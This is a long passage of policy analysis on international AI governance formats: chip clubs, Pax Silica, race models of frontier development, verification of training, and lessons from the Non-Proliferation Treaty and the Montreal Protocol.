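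The most recent large study is more favourable to clubs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let non-members retaliate but assumed that a core of large economies commits first and chooses the most effective tariffs. They found that every country would then join, so nobody would pay the penalties. The club would achieve between 33 and 68 percent of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on its founders. It could sustain a carbon price of $53 if the founders were the European Union and the United States, and $89 if they also included China.

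Who founds a club and whether others believe its commitment matter more than whether outsiders can retaliate. Both conditions are hard to meet, since the founders have to agree among themselves before they have any leverage over others. In climate policy, the strongest club includes China from the start, but nobody in Washington has proposed an AI club that does.

The legal objection is that a uniform tariff on non-members conflicts with trade rules, which generally forbid governments to discriminate between trading partners or to penalize imports for how they were made. Nordhaus accepted this and wanted governments to amend the rules for climate change alone, because he thought it unwise to try to fit the scheme into existing exceptions. He also warned that the scheme could damage the trading system, and that this risk was serious enough to count against it unless the climate benefits were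 clear.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit export bans, but they let a government protect its essential security interests, and the United States relies on that exception for its controls on chips. China challenged those controls at the WTO in 2022. A club that withheld chips from a friendly country because that country's safety laws were weak would probably find it harder to rely on the security exception.

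Tariffs and export controls also differ in who loses. A tariff raises revenue for the country that imposes it, while a ban on chip sales takes customers away from its own companies. A government may accept that loss to slow a rival, but it has less reason to accept it for the sake of another country's testing laws.

### Proposals that require safety measures

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a club with safety conditions in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under their plan, called jurisdictional certification, a new International AI Organization would certify countries that regulate their civilian AI industries to agreed standards, and leave those countries to supervise their own companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

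An uncertified country would lose access to markets and perhaps to hardware, and it could recover both by adopting the required safety rules. China would be eligible on the same terms as Canada. Trager and co-authors drew on existing bodies that set standards for whole countries, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

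Some evidence suggests that such penalties change laws. The US aviation regulator rates other countries' supervision of their airlines against international standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which prevented Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. But the Task Force has found that governments are better at passing the required laws than at making them work.

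AI would be harder to police at a border than aircraft. An airline's nationality is easy to establish, but a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote part of the software in a car. The European Union avoids some of this difficulty by regulating companies directly. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The larger problem is that some government would have to be willing to refuse a certificate to the United States. Other countries have leverage, since American developers need European customers, Taiwanese chip factories and the Dutch machines that equip them. But these governments depend on the United States for their defence, and it is hard to imagine the Netherlands cutting off American chipmakers because Congress had not passed a testing law.

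*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a club founded by the United States and its allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to reduce risks to public safety and global security, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and preventing non-members from undercutting these efforts. They would do this last part through export controls on chips and limits on cloud computing, so countries that refused safety regulation could lose access to hardware.

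The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme, under which the United States helped other countries to use civilian nuclear technology in return for promises about its use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. A club can stop supplying a member that breaks its promises, but it cannot easily recover what it has already delivered. The same is true of chips, though they lose value faster than reactors because newer ones replace them.

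American controls since October 2022 have limited China's access to advanced chips, but Chinese companies still build capable models. This is weak evidence against the proposal to withhold chips from countries until they adopt safety measures, because Washington has never offered to lift its controls in return for such measures. A penalty may slow a country down, but it gives the country no reason to change its conduct if changing wouldn't end the penalty.

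### The June 2026 cut-off and "trusted partners"

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to shut down two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off every foreign user, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers is the easiest of these benefits to take away. The company can close an account within hours, whereas nobody can recall a chip from a foreign data centre or a model that people have downloaded.

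The order made no exception for allies, so there was no club at that point. The following week, G7 leaders meeting at Evian in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. That would have created members and outsiders, with access to those models as the benefit of membership.

The talks left open what would make a partner trusted. The Next Web mentions no safety law, test or incident report that a government would have to provide in return. Trust could mean only that a country would keep the models away from China. At the summit, to which China was not invited, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules for AI, and Canada agreed. Those rules could have included safety conditions, depending on who wrote them.

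In the coalition model, the penalty *p* for being outside is the difference in value to a country between the AI model it loses and the best one it can still get. Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download at little or no cost, so *p* is fairly small for a government that mainly wants translation, tutoring or customer service. It is larger for a government that needs the strongest available system to find weaknesses in its own networks. The threat of losing access would therefore work best on rich countries with much to protect, most of which are already American allies.

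The cut-off may also have made membership look less valuable, because a club needs its members to believe that they will keep receiving the benefit if they meet their obligations. A government that has just seen the United States cut off its allies along with everyone else has reason to fund a domestic alternative, even an inferior one.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the largest AI grouping that resembles a club. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025 (VOA, 2026). India was not in the initial group (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*) but joined later. By June 2026 the members also included Germany, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and the European Union (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*,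 2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan.

The coalition includes most of the countries that make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. Its members could withhold a great deal if they acted together, but its texts do not yet provide for this. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full, identifies two things for the signatories to protect together. The first is sensitive technology that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage if they acquired it. The second is critical infrastructure, such as the ports, power supplies and data networks on which AI supply chains depend.

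The signatories call this protection a shared endeavour and stress cooperation in enforcing their respective policies, so each government keeps its own export rules. The declaration does not name the hostile actors, promise chips to anyone who signs, or specify what happens to a signatory that lets technology leak. It states a common purpose and leaves much of the detail to working groups.

The US government decides who can buy advanced chips separately from Pax Silica membership. In November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, the Commerce Department authorised large chip sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In December, days before the founding declaration, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign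 AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on the day of the San Francisco signing, the department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Membership may well help a government get chips, but it does not guarantee them and does not appear to be necessary.

The Biden administration had come closer to a formal chip club. A rule it issued in January 2025 allowed 18 allies and partners to buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the restrictions on China. The rule's conditions mainly concerned keeping chips and models secure, and access did not depend on a country's laws for testing AI. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main provisions took effect.

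Pax Silica also does not require its members to take safety measures such as testing models, reporting incidents or admitting evaluators. The San Francisco Declaration's five proposed working groups cover "pro-innovation" policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI. The last group could eventually take up safety. The declaration also refers to misuse of sensitive technology that threatens the participants' security, and protecting models from theft would keep them out of some dangerous people's hands.

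In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A signatory that began requiring licenses for frontier models could be accused of breaking that commitment.

A safety condition would be easy to draft, and Pax Silica already includes the suppliers whose cooperation would make it effective. But the coalition seems unlikely to add one for now. It has grown quickly by asking little of its members, and any serious condition would apply first to the United States, since American companies build the models. Even without a safety condition, only ten members signed the San Francisco text at first, though Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, expected Germany,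 Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to A News.

### China's objection to exclusive groups

China rejected the San Francisco Declaration the day after its signing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng reported. Chinese officials had made the same complaint in June. Zhao Haibing, of China's main economic planning agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation that China is setting up.

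The American reply dates from the launch of Pax Silica, which the State Department described as "not about isolating others" and as coordination among partners that want to stay competitive, according to LatestLY. It said the purpose was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a customer. China can apply such pressure through rare earths, which chipmakers need. In October 2025, shortly after the United States had widened its own restrictions, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures within about a month.

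The claim that nobody is being isolated is harder to accept. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but its signing coincided with a rule that names China. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Helberg spoke of a comprehensive victory in the AI race and of the need to "ensure American-led systems are the global default". A club can legitimately pursue that aim, but it offers the country it hopes to defeat no terms for joining.

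China's position has weaknesses too. Its own export controls withhold materials from countries that displease it, and an organisation open to everyone would have the free-rider problem that clubs are meant to solve. China also offers models that anyone can download, but these cannot serve as a benefit of membership because China cannot take them back. They do give countries outside the American groups a substitute for American models, and the more capable they become, the less Washington can ask in return for its own.

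## Which formats suit which AI safety problems

A club relies on penalties to make states do their share. Some safety measures need no penalties, because one state will pay for them for its own reasons or because no state gains by breaking the rules. Whether a measure needs penalties depends largely on how states' efforts combine.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that a shared benefit does not always equal the sum of what everyone contributes. Sometimes only the largest contribution counts (a best-effort problem), and sometimes only the smallest (a weakest-link problem). Scott Barrett built much of his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) on this distinction. Suppose three states contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The result is 9 in a best-effort problem, 2 in a weakest-link problem and 16 in a total-effort problem, where contributions add up. If the least active state adds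 one unit, the best-effort result stays at 9, while the weakest-link result rises to 3 and the total-effort result to 17.

### Best effort, weakest link and total effort

A test that shows whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen is a best-effort problem, because once one institute has a good test, the others can copy it. If the test costs 10 to develop and is worth 15, 6 and 4 to three states, the first state gains 5 by paying for all of it, which makes the three a privileged group in Olson's sense. If the test is worth 8, 7 and 5 instead, no state will pay alone, although the test is worth 20 to the three together, so they have to agree on how to split the cost.

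Barrett set out this condition in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He gives the polio vaccine as an example of a good worth supplying alone, because it was worth more to the United States than it cost to develop, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of a good whose cost countries share. Vaccines for tropical diseases are different from both, because the countries that could afford the research have little to gain from it. Tests of AI models could have the same problem. American and Chinese institutes have good reason to test models in English and Chinese, but much less reason to test whether the safeguards work in Amharic.

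Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be worst in best-effort problems, because a second effort adds nothing and everyone can hope that someone else will go first. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in laboratory games, where free-riding was greatest under the best-effort rule and least under the weakest-link rule. Barrett is more hopeful about best-effort problems mainly because he has unequal states in mind, and a state that gains far more than the others has little reason to wait for them.

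As an example of a weakest-link problem, suppose that three states each hold a copy of a dangerous model and choose how well to guard it, on a scale from 0 to 10. A thief will go for the least guarded copy, so everyone's protection depends on the lowest level chosen. Each level a state chooses lowers its own payoff by 1, and each level of the lowest choice raises every state's payoff by 2. If all three choose 10, each gains 20 − 10 = 10. A state that then drops to 4 saves 6 but loses 12, so it has no reason to cheat. But a state also gains nothing by guarding its copy better than the others do, so if all three expect the others to do nothing, they will all do nothing.

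The same three states fail if one of them cares less about protection. Suppose each level of protection is worth only 0.5 to the third state. It would lose 5 by guarding its copy fully, so it leaves the copy unguarded, and the other two each miss out on a gain of 10. They would do better to pay the third state a little over 5 to guard its copy. Something similar happened with smallpox, which rich countries had eliminated at home but still had to vaccinate against. About $98 million in outside aid helped poorer countries finish eliminating it, and Barrett reports estimated savings of $1.35 billion a year. Even so, he says, governments gave very little beyond what the World Health Organization required, and the campaign nearly failed.

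Incident reports illustrate total effort. Suppose three states can each file ten reports of serious AI failures. Every state gains 1 from what each report teaches, but the reporting state loses 2 through embarrassment and lost business. If all three file everything, each gains 30 − 20 = 10. If one state hides all its failures while the others report, it gains 20 and they gain nothing. So each state does better by staying silent whatever the others do, but if all three stay silent, none gains anything.

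### Coordination and cheating

States guarding AI models face a coordination problem, because once everyone expects a high standard, nobody gains by departing from it. An agreement among them needs only to be clear and well known. States reporting incidents face a cheating problem, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma, so their agreement also needs a way to detect cheating and consequences that states fear.

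Barrett's simplest example of coordination is the side of the road people drive on. Sweden changed sides in 1967 to match its neighbours, and nobody had to threaten it. States can still settle on a poor standard and keep it because changing alone would put them at a disadvantage, and sometimes each prefers its own, as Europe and North America did with television. The United States and China might well disagree over whose tests for dangerous capabilities the world should use, but neither would have much reason to pretend to use one test while using another.

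Cheating was the larger difficulty with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because most countries wanted the others to stop using them while keeping some for themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only 38 rich countries and had no comparable penalty for staying out.

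Barrett credits much of Montreal's success to this design. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) thinks this explanation is incomplete, because manufacturers had cheap and effective substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, while fossil fuels had no such substitute. The objection also applies to AI, because a government that holds back its best AI model has nothing equally good to put in its place. An AI agreement that copied Montreal's penalties might therefore not succeed as Montreal did.

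Governments can sometimes make a cheating problem easier to solve by reducing the incentive to cheat. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintended violations that they report. If a similar arrangement cut the cost of an AI incident report from 2 to 0.8, each state in the example would gain 0.2 from every report it filed, whatever the others did.

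### Sorting the AI safety tasks

| Task | How efforts combine | Main obstacle | Format that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Best effort to invent, then common adoption | Choosing one standard | A few institutes first, then a body open to all |
| Incident reports | Total effort | Reporters expose themselves | Plenary, with a direct line between the main powers |
| Access for evaluators | Total effort among states with developers | Commercial and military secrets | Minilateral group, or a club that makes market access conditional |
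| Limits on development | Weakest link among states that can reach the frontier | Each may gain by cheating | Minilateral group that includes the United States and China |
| Verification | Best effort to invent, weakest link in use | Hidden activity | The states in the limit, plus the makers of chips |

Shared testing methods are the easiest of the five. Governments can exchange them without a treaty, and a method that works can spread because companies prefer one test to many. The reason to involve more states is that a method may ignore the languages and risks of countries that did not help develop it. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* notes that speed is an advantage of groups such as the G7. Speed matters more while a method is being developed than when other states are deciding whether to adopt it.

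Public health offers a warning for AI incident reporting. When SARS broke out in China in late 2002, the authorities kept it secret, and it spread around the world. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China broke no reporting duty. Governments widened the duty in 2005, but several accused China of reporting too slowly again when Covid-19 appeared. An AI reporting rule open to every state would help, especially one like the World Health Organization's health regulations, which bind all members except those that explicitly reject them. It would still need some protection for states that report, since a duty alone has not been enough.

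Only a few states have frontier developers whose models outsiders would want to examine, so an agreement on access for evaluators does not need many members. The members do need to trust each other. An American company might admit British testers, but it is hard to see the US government letting Chinese officials examine an unreleased model, or China allowing the reverse. The two governments could instead exchange test methods and results, or accept testers from a third country. The European Union could make testing a condition of selling in its market, though this would work only on developers that want European customers.

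### A mutual limit on frontier development

A limit on development is the hardest task because one laboratory that pushes ahead carelessly can undo everyone else's restraint, and it may gain a great deal by breaking the limit. A state that leaves its model unguarded has no similar incentive.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. If governments also prefer a joint pause, they face a coordination problem made worse by suspicion. If each would rather lead alone than pause with the others, they face a prisoners' dilemma.

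*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It argues that racing increases the chance of catastrophe and makes the rival more likely to race, and that the winner's advantage may be smaller than supporters of racing suppose. A government that accepted this would have reason to hold back even without a treaty. The argument depends on racing being dangerous enough to outweigh the fear of coming second, and governments that put a high value on military advantage may not accept that.

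Formal models show how much depends on such assumptions. The best known comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster gives everyone 0, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

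Consider the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely by *d* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so disaster strikes half the time. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution, and with five the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

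So fewer teams and less enmity both make the race safer, which supports a small agreement between rivals who could accept losing to each other. A promise to share the gains with the loser would in effect reduce *e*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study such promises. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster from a half to two thirds, because the leading team knows how careful it can be without losing first place, and its lead is usually small.

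Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses once, without being able to watch rivals and respond, and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, only the reckless developer bears the risk. That may describe a firm ruined by a faulty product, but not a pandemic. When everyone shares the harm, fear of it restrains each side less than one might expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if being first brings a large enough advantage, players race however terrible the disaster would be, because each expects the other to go ahead anyway and expose it to the same disaster.

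Mutual restraint becomes possible when rivals can observe each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research advances at half the speed of a race, then keeping level with safety research raises profits by 10 percent a year without risk. In the simplest version, where the danger is constant once the firms get ahead of safety research, the pair do better by racing only if the yearly risk of disaster is below about 10 percent.

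That threshold applies to what the two firms would choose together, but each firm still has to resist pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome at low levels of risk. At intermediate levels both racing and holding back are stable, and at high levels only holding back is. In the middle range, an agreement could work mainly by persuading each side that the other will keep to it, but at low risk it would need real penalties. Governments with different estimates of the risk may therefore disagree about what kind of treaty they need before they discuss its terms. The model counts only harm to the firms, so a government that cared about its citizens should hold back at much lower levels of risk.

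Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that can build a lead internally before its rival notices has more to gain by breaking its word. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result under different assumptions: a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from building more advanced systems, so stopping removes it. When news of a stop travels too slowly, one stable outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm will also keep going if it strongly suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops.

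These results are compatible with the finding that information is dangerous because they concern a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can learn who is ahead before making a single, final choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can see whether a rival has slowed down while there is still time to respond. An agreement on frontier AI should therefore focus on showing quickly whether each side is keeping to the limit, and publishing a ranking of laboratories would do little to support it.

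Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify rules on AI training. Specialised chips would occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the records against the owner's account of its training runs. Governments would also track sales, so that nobody could assemble a secret stock of chips. The scheme assumes that dangerous training still takes thousands of specialised chips, and that inspectors can find nearly all of them. It would also work poorly for chips already in use without the recording system. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to deter a runaway project by threatening to sabotage its data centres instead, but a government would still have to find out about the project in time, and acting on the threat could start a war.

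### How many states a limit needs

One side of this dispute points out that few places can build frontier models. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had recorded was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, although its data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. On this view, the two governments could agree on a limit, and the few others that control the supply of advanced chips could help track where the chips go.

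The other side replies that concentration does not last. Klein and Patrick warned in 2024 that governments could not easily keep access to models within their borders. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, suggested that the map of AI governance would change if others could build successfully on open models, as China had with DeepSeek's R1. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

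In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, but it used a different measure, so the two figures do not show exactly how fast the gap closed. Standard tests may also overstate the abilities of open models that developers have tuned to do well on them. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and the gap may have widened since.

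If the leaders froze development, others would probably take longer to catch up than a lag of three months suggests. Developers of open models often learn from the outputs of closed ones, so they would slow down too. A US–China agreement would also bind the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models. A more serious problem is that training gets cheaper. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run would need an eighth as much after two years, and far more countries could afford it.

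The two sides are partly answering different questions. Limiting the building of the most advanced models still requires agreement among only a few states, because few can afford to build the next generation. Preventing misuse of models that people have already downloaded requires many more states, and the number grows with each capable release. An agreement between the United States and China could deal with misuse only in advance, by forbidding companies to publish the weights of models above some level of danger. As training gets cheaper, more states will also be able to build models at any fixed level, so the agreement would gradually need more members or a limit that covered only the newest models.

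### The best case for each format

The case for a small core is strongest when the danger comes from the next generation of models. Kerry and colleagues make a similar argument about military AI, where they think broader consensus is impossible unless the United States and China agree first. Two governments can also punish cheating more easily than a large group can, for the reasons given in the section on minilateral groups. The case holds only if nobody outside the core can reach the dangerous level while the agreement lasts. It would fail if a third country built a frontier laboratory, or if either government secretly let a company continue. Widening the agreement later could address the first risk, but only better detection would address the second.

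The case for a club is strongest when a task needs reluctant states to take part. A government with large data centres but no frontier developer gains little from letting inspectors in, but a condition on chip sales like the one in *Chips for Peace* would give it a reason to agree. This works only if outsiders want the chips more than they want to avoid inspection, and if members are willing to lose sales. Better Chinese chips would give outsiders less reason to accept inspection, and American companies' wish to sell abroad already makes it harder for members to give up sales. A US–China core could strengthen the club by removing the main alternative supplier, but Beijing is unlikely to agree while Washington restricts China's access to chips.

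The case for a universal body is strongest where harm can start in any country. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Someone who used an open model to design a pathogen would probably still have to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. Many of these companies screen their orders, but a buyer could look for a country where they do not. Screening therefore matters in every state, including those with no AI industry, and rich states would do well to help pay for it. This argument for a universal body assumes that any state left out could undo the work of the rest, which is true of DNA orders and nearly true of downloaded models, but is not true today of training the most advanced models.

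Legitimacy, discussed in the section on the United Nations, is a reason to consult every state about a limit on frontier AI development, but the limit could work even if some states did not sign it.

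## Starting with a few states and widening to all

A small group of governments can write a demanding text quickly, but some AI risks eventually involve every state. Diplomats could therefore try negotiating a demanding agreement among the few governments that want one, then admitting the rest.

### Why the order could matter

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known case for this order in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They argued that a group that starts with the states keenest on cooperation, and admits others as their preferences move closer to its own, will usually end up with a deeper agreement than one that includes every state from the start. For example, six states founded the European Union's predecessors in the 1950s, and the 21 current members that joined later had to accept the rules already in force.

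The order in which states join can change the outcome. In a hypothetical case, five states are setting a common level of restriction on some activity, from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2, and any change needs a two-thirds majority. If all five start together from zero, the level stops at 3, because going higher takes four votes and only three states want to. If the three states that prefer the highest levels start alone, two of them can raise the level to 8. When the other two join, they and the state that prefers 6 want to lower it, but they are one vote short, so it stays at 8.

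Under a simple majority, the five together would settle on 6. The three founders would still reach 8 by themselves, but once the other two joined, a majority would vote the level down to 6, so starting small would gain only a few years at the higher level. The two reluctant states must also be willing to join at 8, far more than either wants. The founders can wait for those states' preferences to change, pay them to join, or penalise them for staying out.

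The political scientist Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that breadth and depth conflict only when every member must accept the same terms. If each member can have its own terms, admitting a reluctant state does not reduce what the others have promised. In the example, the five states could promise 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2. World trade rules work partly this way, since each member negotiates its own list of maximum tariffs.

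Gilligan's reply weakens the case for starting without reluctant states, but it suits some AI problems better than others. It works for incident reports, where every contribution adds something, but not for guarding dangerous models, because thieves will target the country that promised least. A keen state may also refuse to restrict itself unless its main rival accepts the same restriction.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

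Ireland began the process by raising the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that asked nuclear powers not to pass their weapons to other countries. A committee of eighteen nations, which first met in 1962 and was co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the details in Geneva. Five members came from NATO, five from the Soviet bloc, and eight from neither, including India, Brazil, Mexico and Sweden. France never took its seat.

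The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty in 1965. They disagreed mainly over West Germany. The United States was discussing a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several allies, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to rule this out. The Americans dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two delegations gave the committee separate but identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not settled who would inspect civilian nuclear plants in Western Europe, which already had its own inspection system.

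The other states then bargained for about ten months. The 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and others pressed for more, and by January 1968 the text had an article obliging all parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. It also had a stronger article on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the treaty was set to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide how long to extend it. Sweden got "at an early date" added to the disarmament article. When the draft reached the General Assembly that spring, delegates won further wording on access to nuclear equipment and materials.

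The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. France, India and Brazil were among the 21 states that abstained. Sixty-two states signed the treaty on 1 July, and it came into force in March 1970.

Under the treaty, non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Some important states were slow to join. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, while France and China, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel does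 not admit it.

This history supports starting small only for the drafting. The text went from two states to eighteen and then to the whole Assembly, but any state could join the treaty from the day it opened. The two states that began it also gave up the least. They promised not to hand out weapons that they mostly wanted to keep to themselves, while members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspectors and agree not to acquire them. The treaty fits Gilligan's point better, because it combined wide membership with deep obligations by giving two classes of state different duties. India refused to join because the treaty reserves the status of nuclear power for states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which India has always called discriminatory.

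### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer began with a group of willing states. In the early 1980s Canada, the United States, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland wanted controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The European Community, whose companies were large producers, resisted. In 1985 the two sides could agree only on the very general Vienna Convention. They kept negotiating, and 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC use by 1999.

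The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, so states that ratified early would not have to act alone. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import the chemicals from them, and from 1993, a member's exports to them counted against its own consumption limit. A country outside the treaty could escape these restrictions by showing that it met the same limits, so the penalty depended on what it did rather than whether it had signed. American chip controls on China work differently, because no safety measure by Beijing would lift them.

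India and China stayed out at first. Both expected to need many more refrigerators, and they objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In London in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs. They promised $160 million over three years and $80 million more if India and China joined. A committee with seven members from rich countries and seven from developing countries would run the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

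Meanwhile, the obligations became stricter. The London meeting replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 members moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Members could tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without waiting for each parliament to ratify. After 1990, that vote also had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. When Timor-Leste joined in 2009, the protocol became one of the first treaties to which every UN member belonged.

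The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that states can start with a small group, then add members and strengthen their commitments at the same time. But the founding group already included the reluctant European producers, and the founders brought in India and China by changing the agreement as a concession to them, not simply by waiting for their preferences to change.

### What AI lacks, and what it has

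The Institute for Law & AI warns that people who propose modelling AI institutions on organisations set up decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed since then.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | A limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the founders gave up | The option of sharing nuclear weapons | Chemicals for which industry soon had substitutes | The next generation of their best models |
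| What they offered latecomers | Civilian nuclear technology and disarmament talks | Money, extra time and continued trade | Undecided, perhaps models and computing power |
| How others could detect cheating | Inspectors who count nuclear material | Trade records and air samples | Records of chip use, if governments agree to keep them |

Cheating is the greatest difficulty. In 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed rising emissions of a banned CFC. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down on illegal producers. Air sampling cannot detect a secret AI training run. AI also has no working inspection agency, whereas the drafters of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign inspections to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957.

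An AI limit would also differ from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in that its founders would be restraining themselves first. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons while keeping their own. Self-restraint is harder, though it might make the agreement look fairer to other countries.

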